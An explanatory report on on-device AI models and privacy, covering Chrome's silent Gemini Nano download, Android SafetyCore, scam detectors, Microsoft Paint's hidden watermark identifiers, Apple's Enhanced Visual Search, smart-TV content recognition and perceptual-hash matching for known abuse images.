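# Scanning, steering and surveillance through on-device AI models

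## How AI models reach a device and how vendors change them

An on-device AI model runs on the user's own phone, computer, browser or television rather than in a data centre. The vendor (the company that supplies the device, operating system, browser or app and signs its updates) usually chooses the model, delivers it over the internet and replaces it when a newer version is ready. Such models blur nude pictures, flag scam websites, proofread text and summarise pages. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) attributes the spread of on-device models to faster hardware, including chips made for neural networks, and to techniques that shrink model files. These models are attractive because data can stay on the device and answers come without waiting for a connection.

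The vendor still controls the model even though the user owns the hardware. How much control the vendor has depends on which parts of a feature it can alter and what a user would notice if it did.

### The parts of an on-device feature

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Guyomard and colleagues explain that a conventional program consists of instructions for the processor, whereas a model file contains the weights and a description of mathematical operations. A separate program, the inference engine, carries out those operations. A vendor can therefore change the behaviour by replacing the model file, without changing any of the program's code.

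A model's weights alone rarely determine what a feature does. A detector also needs a target list, the set of fingerprints, words or categories it looks for, and a threshold, the score or number of matches at which it acts. If a model gives a picture a nudity score of 0.6, the phone blurs the picture at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The surrounding code determines when the model runs, what it receives and what happens to its output. A feature may also depend on remote settings, which are switches that the vendor's servers send to software already installed, often to turn a feature on for some users before others. Some features contact a server before they act.

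Chrome's scam detector uses nearly all of these. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes the version that Google launched with Chrome 137 in May 2025. Code in the browser checks for page behaviour typical of fake technical-support pages. When it finds some, it sends the page's contents to Gemini Nano, Google's small on-device language model, with a query about, for example, the page's purpose. If the user has opted in to Enhanced Protection, Chrome sends the model's output to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Safe Browsing combines that output with other information and returns a verdict, and Chrome shows a warning if the verdict is bad. Google could make the detector stricter by changing the triggers, the query, the model's weights or the rule the server uses to reach a verdict. Changing the server's rule would not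 alter any files on the user's computer.

According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser checks for a new version of Gemini Nano each time it starts and for updates to supplementary files daily. These files include LoRA weights, small sets of extra numbers that specialise the main model for one job, such as proofreading. Chrome keeps using the old model while it downloads the entire new one in the background, then switches with no downtime.

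Users get no notice of the switch. When a developer, Jeremy Ellis, asked about versions in a Google forum thread, *Chrome Built-in-AI version control* (2025), Thomas Steiner of Google replied that "you won't know when an update has happened", and that nobody can stay on an older model. An internal diagnostics page displays the model's version, but users have to know the page exists. In August 2025 a participant in another thread, *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component* (2025), reported version 2025.06.30.1229. This numbering is separate from Chrome's, so a user who checks only the browser's version cannot tell which model is running.

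### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detectors compute a short fingerprint of a file, or take a web address, and look for it in a list that someone has supplied. Safe Browsing's blocklists work this way. For pictures, vendors can use a perceptual hash, a fingerprint designed to change little or not at all when the picture is slightly edited. A list matcher is meant to find only what someone has already found and listed, so it is slow to catch new material. Bawa and colleagues report that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, often too briefly for Google's crawlers to reach it.

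A classifier learns numbers, called weights, from many labelled examples and uses them to score a new input for each category. Because it doesn't match inputs against a list of known items, it can flag a picture nobody has seen before, but it can also misjudge one. The image classifier that Guyomard and colleagues examined takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four scores. Some of these scores were above 0.5 for explicit pictures, and all were below 0.5 for harmless ones. To make a classifier detect a new kind of content, the vendor generally has to retrain it and ship new weights.

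Language models are more flexible. A developer can give one some text and a question in ordinary words, such as what a web page seems to want from its visitor, and use the answer as a detection result. Changing the target may then require only a new question. Anyone monitoring detectors by watching model files could therefore miss a new detection task, because a general-purpose model already on the disk could take it on without any change to its weights.

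### Detecting, reporting, refusing and steering

Detecting means producing a result, for instance that a picture probably shows nudity. Reporting means sending that result, or the content itself, to someone other than the user. Refusing means declining to do what the user asked. Steering is broader and means shaping what users read, write or can do through a model's suggestions, omissions or refusals. A writing assistant steers if it refuses to draft a letter on some subject. It also steers if it drafts the letter but always leaves out a particular argument, which the user is less likely to notice.

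According to Google's help page, the Sensitive Content Warnings feature in Google Messages detects nudity on the phone, blurs the picture and shows a warning, but does not send the detected images to Google. Chrome's scam detector, for people in Enhanced Protection, both detects and reports. The difference lies in the code around the model, since the same weights could serve either design. Finding a classifier on a phone therefore does not establish that the phone reports on its owner. If it does not report now, nothing in the weights would prevent reporting from being added later.

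### What a signature proves

Devices use digital signatures to decide whether to accept an update. The vendor holds a secret number, the private key, and the device carries a matching public key. Before releasing an update, the vendor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of it and uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The device computes the fingerprint again from the file it received and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if even one byte has been altered. Without the private key, an outsider cannot in practice produce a signature that passes.

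The signature check shows that someone with the key approved these exact bytes. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and lists ways a program may be correctly signed even though its maker never meant to release it: a thief steals the key, an insider misuses it, or an internal test build gets out. PrivacySavvy's *Google Launches Public Ledger to Verify Android Apps* describes a recent case in which attackers put a backdoor into Windows installers for DAEMON Tools. The installers came from the official website and carried the developers' valid certificates.

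Even without a thief, a vendor can sign an update that works exactly as the vendor intended but that users would object to if they understood it. A skilled outsider can at least try to read the instructions in ordinary code. A file of weights may contain billions of numbers, and a valid signature doesn't show what they make the model detect or leave out.

A signature also doesn't show who else received the same file. An ordinary update goes to everyone with the product, including researchers who might spot a suspicious change. A targeted update goes to one person or a chosen group, yet passes the same signature check. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) warned early that governments or criminals might coerce or bribe vendors into sending compromised updates to particular users. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) uses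 the term "targeted backdoors" for manipulated versions that carry a correct signature. *Contour* (2017) cites a well-known precedent from 2016, when a US court ordered Apple to produce and sign custom firmware that would disable security measures on a phone the FBI wanted to unlock. One response is a transparency log, a public record of released versions from which a one-off version would be noticeably missing.

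Finding different models on two devices is weak evidence of targeting, because vendors have ordinary reasons to send different files to different people. According to Google's documentation, Chrome measures the graphics processor and then picks a larger Gemini Nano (about four billion parameters, the learned numbers in the weights), a smaller one (about two billion), or none if the hardware falls short. Vendors can also use remote settings to release a feature first in one country or to one group of users. A targeted update could go unnoticed among these normal differences.

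### Chrome's download of Gemini Nano

Google has offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. In May 2026, Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who writes the website That Privacy Guy, published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a careful record of one download. Forum users had already been mentioning the large file for over a year.

On 23 April, Hanff created a fresh Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. The audit software opened a page, waited five minutes, closed the browser and went on to the next site. No human typed or clicked anything in that profile. On 29 April, Hanff noticed that it contained about 4 GB of model weights and checked the log in which macOS records every file that any program creates, changes or deletes. Chrome had created the model's directory on the afternoon of 24 April and moved the finished weights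 into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later, without showing a prompt.

The log also shows that one "model" consists of several components. A configuration file arrived with the weights, and four smaller models registered at the same moment. Hanff identifies these as companions that handle text safety and prompt routing. A 7 MB control component, which Chrome uses to find the weights, had reached the machine on 20 April, before the profile existed. It travelled over an unencrypted connection, with a signature inside the package to protect against tampering. The weights were version 2025.8.8.1141, later than the version the forum participant had seen the previous August.

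The cause of the download is less certain. Hanff points to a remotely controlled setting named OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload, which was active in the profile. According to Google's documentation, the first call to one of Chrome's built-in AI functions starts the download, and checking whether the model is available can sometimes start it too, if the check comes soon after a new profile starts up and scam detection is active. Automated visits to 100 websites in a new profile could have met either condition without any human action. The explanations are compatible, and the record Hanff published is not enough to determine which applies.

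Other people's checks confirmed the download, but not on most of the computers tested. A reporter for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* found the file on one Mac, deleted its directory and saw it return several minutes later, but did not find it on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* reports no such file on any of the systems its editors tested with Chrome 148. Hanff's evidence that the file returns after deletion came from other people's accounts of it on Windows, so Engadget's small experiment is useful support.

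Google replied that the model powers scam detection and functions for web developers "without sending your data to the cloud", and that Chrome removes it when a device runs low on resources. It added that in February 2026 it had begun rolling out a setting that turns off and deletes the model, after which Chrome no longer downloads or updates it. Hanff had written that only experimental flags, administrators' tools or removing Chrome would stop the model from returning after deletion. Engadget found the new setting in Chrome. Editors at heise online could not find it on their machines, which did not have the model either.

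That pairing fits Hanff's data, in which one rollout flag controlled both the background download and the display of the on-device AI settings. If the same flag turns on both, the user has a way to refuse from about the time the download becomes possible, but nothing prompts them to look for it. The evidence therefore supports a slightly weaker claim than Hanff's conclusion that installation begins before the user has any way to refuse.

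The test is strong evidence on consent, because Chrome put a 4 GB file on a computer whose user had requested no AI feature and had seen no notice. Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware* (2026), which defends the model as good for privacy, agrees that there was no prompt, though it suggests that users probably gave a general permission when they installed the browser. Hanff argues that the download broke Article 5(3) of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's equipment, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. This argument applies even if no data leaves the device. It depends on whether a model that Chrome downloads in advance, for features the user may never open, can count as strictly necessary. Hanff points out that Chrome works without the file,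 which weakens Google's case on that question.

Hanff drew on the macOS file log, Chrome's stored state, its feature flags and the updater's logs, all of which concern the model's delivery. They show that Chrome checked the graphics hardware and memory to see whether the machine qualified, and that it ran the model once to validate it. They do not show surveillance, such as Gemini Nano reading the pages visited during the audit or anything from those pages going to Google.

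Google's assurance about local processing has limits, because the published design of the scam detector sends the model's output to Safe Browsing for some users. In Chrome 148, Google removed the words "without sending your data to Google servers" from the description of the setting. heise online's *Chrome* confirmed the change on a Mac. Hanff publicly asked whether the old text had been inaccurate, the design had changed, or lawyers had wanted the words removed. The edit is consistent with all three explanations and is not by itself evidence of a new flow of data.

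### SafetyCore on Android

A similar dispute arose over Android a year earlier. In late 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, a system service for phones running Android 9 or later that supplies the classifier behind Sensitive Content Warnings. Android Authority noted that Google had announced the warnings without mentioning that a separate app would power them. Users then found an unfamiliar app on their phones. Malwarebytes' *Android happy to check your nudes before you forward them* (2025) describes their "surprise and outrage" and objects that Google was looking at pictures sent through encrypted messages.

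Detecting content on a device is separate from reporting it. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* states that the service runs only when an app asks it to classify something, that classification happens on the device, and that neither the content nor the results go to Google's servers. Google also told The Hacker News for *Android SafetyCore* (2025) that an app can make such a request only through a feature that is optional to enable. The warnings are optional for adults and on by default for users under 18, but the service itself was installed on phones whether or not anyone wanted the warnings.

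The independent analysis by Guyomard and colleagues supports part of this account. On a Pixel 6 phone, they found the classifier among the service's downloaded data, as a separate file in a common format for mobile models. It behaved as a detector of explicit images, and when it flagged a picture, Google Messages blurred the picture and warned the user. They also say that every Android device shares the same model, so their findings could hold for other phones, at least until the next update. They repeat Google's statement that pictures stay on the device, but they studied the model and not the service's network traffic, so Google's description remains the main evidence on reporting.

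SafetyCore also differs from a model built into a single app, because any app that integrates with it can request a classification. In early 2025 only Google Messages did so. By September 2026 Android Authority had found code in an Android app package suggesting that Google was preparing to add the same warnings to the system's photo picker, where users choose pictures to share with apps. This would widen the range of pictures the classifier processes without changing its weights, categories or threshold.

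## What "on the device" promises and what can still leave it

Google defends both Gemini Nano in Chrome and SafetyCore with the same privacy argument. The argument is that the model runs on the user's own hardware, so the pages, pictures or messages it processes stay there and nobody else learns anything from them.

Running a model on the device doesn't guarantee that the user's information stays private. A program can run a model on a laptop and then send the answer to a server, as Chrome's scam detector does for some users. Even if the content stays on the device, a conclusion drawn from it can leave. And someone who picks up the device can learn what is on it even if nothing is sent. The label "on-device" covers only the first of four useful questions about any such feature: where the model runs, what it may read, what leaves the device, and who decides.

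### What a local model may read

Local processing is an especially weak guarantee of privacy when a vendor builds AI into the operating system. An ordinary app can mostly read only what its user has put into it or allowed it to open, but a system-wide assistant may be able to draw on email, calendars, messages and documents at once. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) imagine an assistant that prepares its user for a meeting and offers to send a follow-up email. It needs only one calendar entry, one folder and a few work messages. If it also searches personal mail, a remark about medical leave could turn up in a draft to colleagues. If the user sent that draft, the remark would leak even though the model had run entirely on the laptop.

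Chung and Badhe also look at what an assistant stores, which may include summaries, search indexes and inferred facts that can outlast the original message. Survivors of domestic abuse may share a device with someone who can search the assistant's history. Journalists, doctors and lawyers may have to unlock an index for the authorities. In these cases the information reaches another person without crossing a network.

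To see how vendors limit such risks, Chung and Badhe read the public documentation of four systems. Apple's Foundation Models and the Android service behind Gemini Nano run language models on the device for apps to call. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests on Apple's servers. Microsoft Recall saves snapshots of a Windows user's screen and makes them searchable. Chung and Badhe graded the documented controls from 0 to 3. All four systems got a 1 for limiting which data a feature may draw on, because the documents describe broad boundaries, such as which app or account can make a request, but no limits tailored to the task. Chung and Badhe could not grade any of the systems' controls over outside tools and requests sent elsewhere, because the documents left open questions about notifying users.

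Microsoft states that Recall stores and analyses snapshots without using the cloud. Chung and Badhe accept this but list separate paths around the feature, including requests for information about web pages, screenshots attached to feedback, and diagnostics. Each could send data off the device even if Microsoft's statement about snapshots is true, so a statement about the main function is not enough to show that nothing leaves.

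Chung and Badhe tested no software, so a low grade may reflect thin documentation rather than weak protection. Both work for Google, which makes one of the four systems. But they assume the vendor does not deliberately steal data or ship a hostile update, so their argument that local processing is not enough doesn't depend on suspecting anyone of bad faith.

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can infer from ordinary phone data. They built an app called Priva-See to imitate what an advertising company could do with the permissions that social media apps commonly request. They recruited 465 adults in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and paid each $15. The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location, and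 ten photos chosen as likely to be revealing. Two openly available Llama models then guessed at matters such as health, politics and relationships. A further step picked out guesses that looked sensitive, specific and accurate, and each participant rated five of these.

Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. One participant confirmed a guess that named both an attention disorder and the drug taken for it. The model also suggested a pregnancy from a calendar entry containing the word "ultrasound", and membership of a particular church from the organisation names in someone's contact list. Nearly a tenth of the guesses concerned a family member or a relationship and 2.2% concerned a child, so one person's permission exposed other people too. Seeing the guesses changed what participants said they would share in future.

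The accuracy figure needs some care because it covers only guesses that the system had already selected as promising, and the participants themselves judged whether they were right. Radway and colleagues compare it with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right 24.4% of the time about age and gender, but that is a different task. They also call their results a lower bound, since companies have far more data and computing power than a university team. This is reasonable for a company with a data centre but not for a model on a phone, because Priva-See's models ran on a university cluster and were much larger. Its text model has 70 billion parameters, while Gemini Nano in Chrome has two to four billion.

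The study is therefore good evidence of what the data can reveal, but weaker evidence of what a phone could work out by itself today. This difference matters less as the AI models that run on phones improve. An app could then analyse the photos locally and send its maker a single word, such as "pregnant". The maker could truthfully say that the photos never left the phone, but the user would have lost more privacy than if the app had uploaded a hundred landscape photos.

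### Degrees of reporting

Systems differ widely in what they report and how much say the user has. The mildest only show the user a warning. A device may also let the user send a report after a warning. Some software sends aggregate counts, such as the number of warnings shown in a week, without the content that caused them. The most intrusive systems report automatically, without letting the user decide about the particular message, page or picture.

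By Google's description, its scam call detector is one of the milder cases. Announcing it in May 2024, Google said that Gemini Nano would alert people during a call if the conversation followed a pattern common in scams, and that the conversation "stays private to you". BGR's *Google Launches New AI-Powered Scam Detection On Android* describes the later release, which added live warnings to Google's phone and messaging apps.

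The version for text messages adds an option to report a conversation. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* says that the model keeps checking as a conversation develops, because many scams begin with harmless small talk, and that the user can dismiss the warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features for Android* reports that the detector is on by default and checks messages from people outside the user's contacts. A report sends the sender's details and recent messages to Google and mobile carriers. The recipient makes that choice for the sender too, which is reasonable if the sender is a criminal but less so if the model has misjudged a stranger.

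In October 2026 Google extended these protections. *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* (Moon, 2026) mentions a safeguard that hides banking details while someone shares their screen. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes protection that ends a call for the user. Hanging up sends nobody a report, but it takes away a decision that a warning would have left to the user. A system can therefore report little and still exercise a good deal of control.

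The same month, *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) presented a message detector that Google DeepMind had developed with GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The detector uses small versions of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. Geewax and de Andrés describe it as having "zero cloud data egress", meaning no data goes to the cloud. GovTech released a test version for Android on 4 November under the name AntiScam Pango.

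Pango covers WhatsApp and Telegram as well as ordinary text messages. Wong (2026), in *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations*, explains that it works from the notifications that messages produce. WhatsApp chats have end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo, but the phone has already decrypted a message by the time it displays the notification, so Pango can check it without breaking the encryption. This is a form of client-side scanning, which means checking content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, for material that someone else has specified.

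Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026) gives more detail on what leaves the phone. Message text leaves only if the user submits a report. The app may also send technical data it needs to operate and, if the user has separately agreed, usage information. The zero-egress slogan therefore fairly describes the analysis but is too broad for the whole app. Pango explains why a message looks suspicious but does not block or delete it. It mainly recognises scams in English and misses messages that produce no notification. No one has independently checked how well it works in wide use.

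Users, a government agency and the agency's partner share control over Pango. Users choose whether to install it, grant it access to notifications and send a report. The agency supplies the detector and decides with its partner what counts as a scam. Few people will object to detecting scams, but access to notifications can also expose messages from banks, clinics and employers, and users rely on the app's code to ignore whatever isn't a scam.

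Aggregate counts are often harmless, but their safety depends on the size of the group. If only one phone in a district runs a certain test version, a weekly count of one warning for that group is information about the phone's owner. Chung and Badhe point out that a region, a software version, a policy setting and a type of task can together single out a small set of devices. Their proposal for monitoring fleets of work computers therefore withholds any figure for a group below a fixed minimum size.

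Chrome's scam detector goes further, because it sends reports without asking the user about each page. Users in Enhanced Protection agreed to this once, in the settings, but the report helps protect them from the site. Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to check photos for known images of child abuse would have had far more serious consequences, because its reports would have been about the user.

### The argument over call scanning

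Google's 2024 announcement drew immediate criticism, and the technology site TechCrunch quoted three experts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, warned that scanning introduced for a good purpose could become more invasive. He imagined services refusing to carry people's data unless they attached a mathematical proof that it had passed a scan. Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, welcomed protection against scams but feared that others would reuse the capability for social surveillance. Michael Veale, who studies technology law, pointed to European Union proposals that could make scanning compulsory.

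Nadim Kobeissi, also a cryptographer, replied two days after the announcement in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024), on nadim.computer. He had lobbied against Apple's 2021 plan and opposes laws that would require messaging apps to scan for abuse images. He argues that these proposals are dangerous because they report on people, not because of where the scanning happens. Apple designed its system to report users to the company and, through it, to the police, whereas Google's call detector, as Google describes it, alerts only the phone's user.

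To support this, Kobeissi lists software that already reads private material. Apple's mail program has filtered spam for decades, and its photo library sorts pictures by faces, places and pets. Hardly anyone calls a spam filter surveillance, because the result stays with the user. A language model is a more sophisticated filter, but Kobeissi thinks the sophistication adds no privacy risk unless the software sends something off the device. He finds the worry about new uses "somewhat reasonable", but asks for evidence that Google or anyone else plans any. He considers Green's scenario entirely speculative.

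This is a strong argument about the feature Google announced. If a detector sends nothing and stores nothing, the vendor has no record to misuse or hand over. A definition of surveillance that covered every spam filter would be useless. Kobeissi is also right that the critics were making a prediction, and that predictions need support.

Kobeissi and the critics disagree about whether to judge a feature by its present version or by what an update could add. Kobeissi treats the lack of a reporting path as the main safeguard, while the critics think it would be the easiest part to add once millions of phones can analyze conversations. An update could add a reporting path without changing the model, though this doesn't show that the vendor will send such an update. Kobeissi's conclusion also depends on the scanning being "truly completely local", which users largely have to take on trust.

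Google's later products support each side a little. Chrome's scam detector, launched a year after the announcement, reports to a server, which is the sort of concrete step Kobeissi had asked critics to identify. But its reports are optional and concern websites rather than their visitors, so it is far from social surveillance.

The claim that a more capable model adds no risk by itself is the weakest part of the defence. It holds for a detector that keeps nothing once a call ends, but not for software such as Recall that builds a searchable record, because a partner, an employer or the police may get hold of the device. The Priva-See results also show that a capable model can extract more from the same data than a spam filter can, which increases the potential harm if anything is ever stored or sent.

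### The identifier in pictures made with Microsoft Paint

Microsoft Paint can now generate pictures from a written description. On Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip built for AI, it can do so with a model on the machine. The software engineer Xusheng Li expected to find that Paint called a remote service. Li (2026) recounts in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* that the program's folder contained four model files, the largest about 300 MB.

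The folder also held a 1.67 MB component called Watermarker. Paint has an optional visible watermark, a small Copilot logo in the corner, but the component seemed suspiciously large for just pasting a logo. Li had an AI tool analyse the code and found a second function, which writes an invisible mark into the picture. Paint calls this function after generating an image locally.

The mark contains a GUID, a 16-byte number long enough that no two should ever be the same. Li traced the GUID to a Microsoft server. Before Paint generates anything, it sends the user's written description to that server to be checked for forbidden content. The server returns a moderated version of the description together with the GUID. The computer then makes the picture, and Paint hides the GUID in the pixels.

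CyberInsider's coverage of the findings adds that Paint also sends the chosen style and that Li reproduced the requests to the moderation service. The hidden message is 144 bits long, and each bit is repeated in several parts of the picture. The changes are too slight to notice, although a test image of 512 by 512 pixels had many altered pixels. The same GUID also appears in the file's Content Credentials, which are standard metadata about how a picture was made.

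Users have little control over the hidden mark, which remains even if they turn off the visible logo. If Paint cannot write the mark, it treats the generation as failed and shows an error. Microsoft's Photos app uses the same component, but Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* reports that Photos logs the error and delivers the picture anyway.

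Two things leave the computer. The written description goes to Microsoft immediately, and it may be more private than the picture, for instance if someone describes a relative's illness or an invention. Microsoft discloses that its image tools use online content filtering, though a person who reads "generated locally" might not expect it. The GUID leaves later, when the user posts or emails the picture. No network monitor on the computer would flag this as a report to Microsoft, because the user sends the picture, usually to somebody else. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft discloses the attached credentials but is less clear that moderation also produces an identifier that is embedded in the pixels.

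The GUID appears to be unique to one generation and is not a fixed number for a user or a computer, so two pictures by the same person would carry different GUIDs. To link a picture to a name, Microsoft would need to have kept a record connecting the GUID to an account, a device or a network address. It could create such a record because its server receives the request. CyberInsider's account of the analysis contains no evidence that Microsoft keeps one, for how long, or who can search it. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) goes further than these findings when it warns that the code "can point straight back to you personally".

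The concern is still fair. CyberInsider notes recent cases in which a different, persistent Windows identifier helped investigators connect online activity to a particular computer. Tom's Hardware mentions a possible legal reason for the mark. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required AI-generated content to carry a mark that machines can detect. Tom's Hardware also observes that the rule does not require a different identifier for each request, and an identical mark in every picture would show that AI made it. A unique number also makes it possible to look up a particular request, if Microsoft has kept a record of it under its retention policy.

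### Apple's Enhanced Visual Search

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search isolates the question of consent more clearly, because Apple took great care to limit the information its servers could obtain. The feature, released with Apple's 2024 phone and computer software, lets people find photos by typing a landmark's name. A phone cannot easily hold an index of all the world's landmarks, so it uses one on Apple's servers. Apple turned the feature on by default.

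Apple explained the design in *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem*, an October 2024 article on its machine learning research site. A model on the device first looks for a part of a photo that might show a landmark. If it finds one, it converts that part into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar-looking places. The device then encrypts the embedding with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Apple's server compares the encrypted embedding with those in its index and returns an encrypted answer that only the device can decrypt. The device then picks the best match and labels the photo.

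Comparing an encrypted embedding with the entire index would take too long, so the device specifies which part of the index the server should search. The server can read that instruction, which gives a rough hint about what the photo shows. Apple therefore has devices mix fake queries with real ones. Requests also travel through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address from Apple. With this design, Apple receives neither the photo nor a readable description of it, and would struggle to identify who sent the request.

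In December 2024 the software developer Jeff Johnson drew attention to the setting in a blog post, *Apple Photos phones home on iOS 18 and macOS 15*. Johnson objected that devices had begun to send data derived from private photos before their owners had heard of the feature, and argued that each owner should decide how much risk to accept. Encryption software can have bugs, and most people cannot check Apple's. Green, the critic of call scanning, was also frustrated to learn of the service only after it was running.

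The cryptography protects what leaves the device well, but it doesn't settle who decides whether to send it. The argument that consent is unnecessary because nobody learns anything assumes that the protection works as described, which users have had no chance to consider. A prompt about homomorphic encryption would mean little to most people, but Apple could have simply asked whether to look up landmarks online. People who find the switch later can stop new queries but cannot take back those their devices have already sent.

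### Televisions that recognise what is on the screen

Long before phones had language models, smart televisions used a milder form of local processing, with weaker protection. Automatic content recognition captures what is on the screen at short intervals and reduces it to fingerprints. The television sends these to the vendor or its partner, whose servers compare them with a library of programmes and advertisements. The picture need not leave the television, but a match still gives the company the title and the time of viewing, which advertisers want.

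Gianluca Anselmi, Yash Vekaria and colleagues measured this traffic in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, which they presented at the Internet Measurement Conference in 2024. They tested Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States. Because the traffic was encrypted, they recorded which servers each television contacted, how often and with how much data. They compared broadcast channels, free streaming channels from the manufacturer, apps such as Netflix, a device connected by an HDMI cable, a phone casting its screen, and an idle television. They repeated the sessions with the user logged in and logged out, and with tracking allowed and refused.

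LG's televisions sent data to the recognition servers about every 15 seconds and Samsung's about once a minute. They captured content far more often, every 10 milliseconds for LG and every 500 milliseconds for Samsung. Recognition continued when the television served only as a display for a device connected by HDMI, such as a games console or a laptop. It worked differently inside apps such as Netflix. The manufacturers' free streaming channels triggered recognition in the United States but not in Britain. Logging out made no real difference, but opting out stopped the traffic to the recognition servers.

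That last result helps people who find the settings. Because the contents were encrypted, the study could not show what the servers did with fingerprints from a laptop screen. A private letter on that screen would match nothing in a library of films, but its fingerprint would still have left the house. On the scale of reporting, this is an automatic report, and in most households it runs for hours a day.

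American authorities have treated the practice as a question of deception. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission and the state of New Jersey accused the manufacturer Vizio of collecting second-by-second viewing data from 11 million televisions without the owners' knowledge. Vizio paid $2.2 million and agreed to obtain express consent. In December 2025 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL on similar grounds. Samsung settled with Texas in February 2026 and agreed to collect such data from Texans only with their express consent. These cases rest on what the companies told buyers, so a television may still send fingerprints if its owner has clearly agreed.

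## Matching photos against a list of known images

A television's fingerprints are useful to the vendor because someone holds a library to compare them with. Technology companies use the same method to find illegal photographs, mainly child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A child-protection organisation confirms that an image is illegal, computes its fingerprint and adds it to a list. A company can then run software that looks for copies without being sent the image itself.

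Companies that check photos against a list of known images generally do so on their servers, after users have uploaded the photos. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would do part of the work before the upload. It never launched the system, but it published the design in unusual detail.

### Two kinds of hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits of fixed length. The fingerprint in a signature check is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one bit of the file changes. This avalanche effect makes cryptographic hashes bad at finding photos, because resaving a picture at lower quality changes its hash even though the picture looks the same. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) reports that forensic examiners still widely use cryptographic hashes to look for CSAM.

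A perceptual hash should barely change when someone edits a picture slightly, and different pictures should get very different hashes. Chen, Gan and Yu (2024), in *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*, call the first property robustness and the second discrimination, and note that improving one generally worsens the other.

Facebook developed one such hash, PDQ, and *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) gives a simplified account of how it works. The software averages small areas of the picture to shrink it, then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of broad and fine patterns of light and dark. It keeps a 16-by-16 grid of values and writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the rest, which gives 256 bits. Mild compression hardly affects the broad patterns, so it flips few bits.

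The usual tool for finding CSAM is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid began developing in 2009. The original version turned a picture black and white, divided it into squares and measured the shading in each. Microsoft has never published the full design. Outsiders have trouble testing PhotoDNA because Microsoft controls access to it, and McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their comparison for that reason.

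### The matching rule

Software compares two hashes made of bits by counting the positions at which they differ, which gives the Hamming distance, *d*. If *h(x)* is the hash of photo *x* and *t* is the threshold, the software flags *x* if *d(h(x), l) < t* for at least one hash *l* on the target list. Hashes made of measurements rather than bits need another measure of distance, but the same rule applies.

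Suppose that hashes have 16 bits and that the list contains one entry, 1011 0010 1110 0101.

| Photo | Hash | Distance from the listed hash |
|---|---|---|
| Recompressed copy | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 |
| Cropped copy | 1001 0110 1110 0111 | 3 |
| Unrelated photo | 0010 1011 1000 1100 | 8 |

With a threshold of 4, the software flags both copies and ignores the unrelated photo. With a threshold of 2 it misses the cropped copy, and with a threshold of 9 it flags all three.

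Real hashes are longer, which makes it easier to tell copies from unrelated pictures. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits. For PDQ that means a distance of about 128, and its designers consider 30 or less a confident match. If the bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would fall within 30 about once in 10^38 comparisons.

However, real pictures share skies, borders and plain backgrounds, and some hash functions handle these badly. McKeown and Buchanan hashed a million photos from Flickr and made about 50 million comparisons between different photos. For most of the functions they tested, the distances centred on one half, as intended. But one function based on colour produced three groups of more than 20,000 photos, with every photo in a group sharing the same hash, and another produced a group of 5,527. PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash produced no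 group larger than five.

### Missed copies and false matches

Raising the threshold catches more edited copies but also flags more innocent photos. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) illustrates this trade-off with thresholds at which 1% of harmless images triggered a match. These were a distance of about 83 bits out of 256 for PDQ and between 9 and 10 bits out of 96 for NeuralHash. At that rate, someone with 20,000 harmless photos would have 200 false matches. A company would presumably choose stricter thresholds.

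A longer list makes false matches more likely, because the software compares each photo with every entry and any comparison can be wrong. Almost all photos are innocent, so even a very low error rate can produce more false matches than true ones.

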